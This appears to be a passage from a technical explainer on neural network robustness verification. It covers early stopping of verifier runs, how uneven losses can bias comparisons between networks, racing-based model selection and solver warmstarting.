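Suppose a researcher first runs n₀ images to the full limit for training and then uses early stopping on n more. If early stopping saves a share s of the time on those n images, and the two groups are equally hard, the saving on the whole test set is

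s × n/(n₀ + n).

With s = 64% and 800 training images, about the number used in the larger experiments, the saving is 59% on a test set of 10,000 images but only 13% on one of 1,000. The method is therefore most useful for large test sets or for repeated tests of the same network.

The forests also learn to predict timeouts at one particular limit, so a run that they correctly stop under a 600-second limit might have finished after 700 seconds. Kaulen and colleagues tried to predict the running time itself from the first 10 seconds, with mixed results. For α,β-CROWN, the rank correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.95 on the "5 100" network but −0.37 on the large convolutional MNIST network. In his thesis, König suggests predicting the time needed beyond the limit as future work. He notes that this would require much longer runs to find out whether and when verifiers solve the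 hard instances.

### When errors differ between networks

Even a small loss can affect a comparison if it falls mostly on one network. Suppose network A has a verified accuracy of 62.0% with full runs and network B has 62.4%. B's proofs tend to take longer, so early stopping lowers B's figure by 0.8 points but A's by only 0.1. A then ranks ahead of B, with 61.9% to 61.6%. Differences of this size are plausible, since α,β-CROWN's losses on the MNIST networks ranged from none to ten of the first 1,000 images.

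The test for a conclusive lead still works if the stopped runs count as unresolved. In the example, A's lead of 0.3 points would pass only if B's unresolved share were below 0.3%, but the lost proofs alone make up 0.8%.

A researcher can estimate how much verified accuracy is lost by stopping runs early by letting a random sample of the flagged runs continue to the limit. Suppose the forests flag 600 of 10,000 images, and 60 of these runs continue. If none of the 60 finishes, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the flagged runs would have finished, which is fewer than 30 images, or 0.3 percentage points of verified accuracy. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, the 60 runs take less than 17 hours, while continuing all 600 could take 167. Repeating this for each network would show whether some networks lose more than others.

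### Dropping whole networks

A researcher who only wants to find the most robust of several networks can save even more time by dropping the weaker ones early. König, Hoos and van Rijn (2024) proposed a way to do this in *Accelerating Adversarially Robust Model Selection for Deep Neural Networks via Racing*. Their method runs the verifier on each remaining network for one image, drops the networks with fewer proofs than the leader, and continues with the next image. Because the method counts only proofs, a timeout has the same effect as a counterexample.

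Verification of each network starts with the images on which its two highest class scores are closest, since a small change to these images is more likely to alter the network's answer. A network that is robust on these images is probably robust on many of the easier ones too.

One race was between 31 MNIST networks and another between 27 CIFAR-10 networks, each on 100 images with a limit of 3,600 seconds per image. According to König's thesis, the MNIST race took 12.8 hours, compared with 1,381 hours for testing every network on every image, and the CIFAR-10 race took 13.2 hours, compared with 558. Each race selected a network with the highest verified accuracy in its group. When the images were in random order, the same kind of race always selected a CIFAR-10 network with lower verified accuracy.

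These candidates were unusually easy to separate. The verifiers found no robust images for 12 of the MNIST networks and 15 of the CIFAR-10 networks, while some MNIST networks were robust on all 100 images. Racing closely matched networks would be riskier, because a single timeout can eliminate the best one. If A times out on its first image and B doesn't, the race drops A, even if more images would have been proved robust for A by the end. König also tested a more cautious race that drops a network only when a statistical test finds it significantly worse, but this took longer. Neither race gives a full verified accuracy for the networks it drops.

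Another option is to use quick proofs instead of the full search, as Kaulen and colleagues did to choose finalists in their comparison of certified training methods. They started with the bounds that took the least computation and used more demanding ones only for images that were still unproved. Only the finalists went through branch and bound, because running it on every configuration would have taken too long. However, quick proofs give only a lower bound on what a full search would prove, so a robust network that needs long searches may be rejected early.

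### Reusing earlier solutions

More recent work tries to make the runs shorter. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested giving a solver information from earlier solutions after changes to the perturbation radius, the input data or the network. This significantly reduced verification time in most cases and solved some instances that had timed out when the solver started from scratch. Unlike early stopping, warmstarting can therefore raise verified accuracy under the same time limit if some of the newly solved instances are proved robust.
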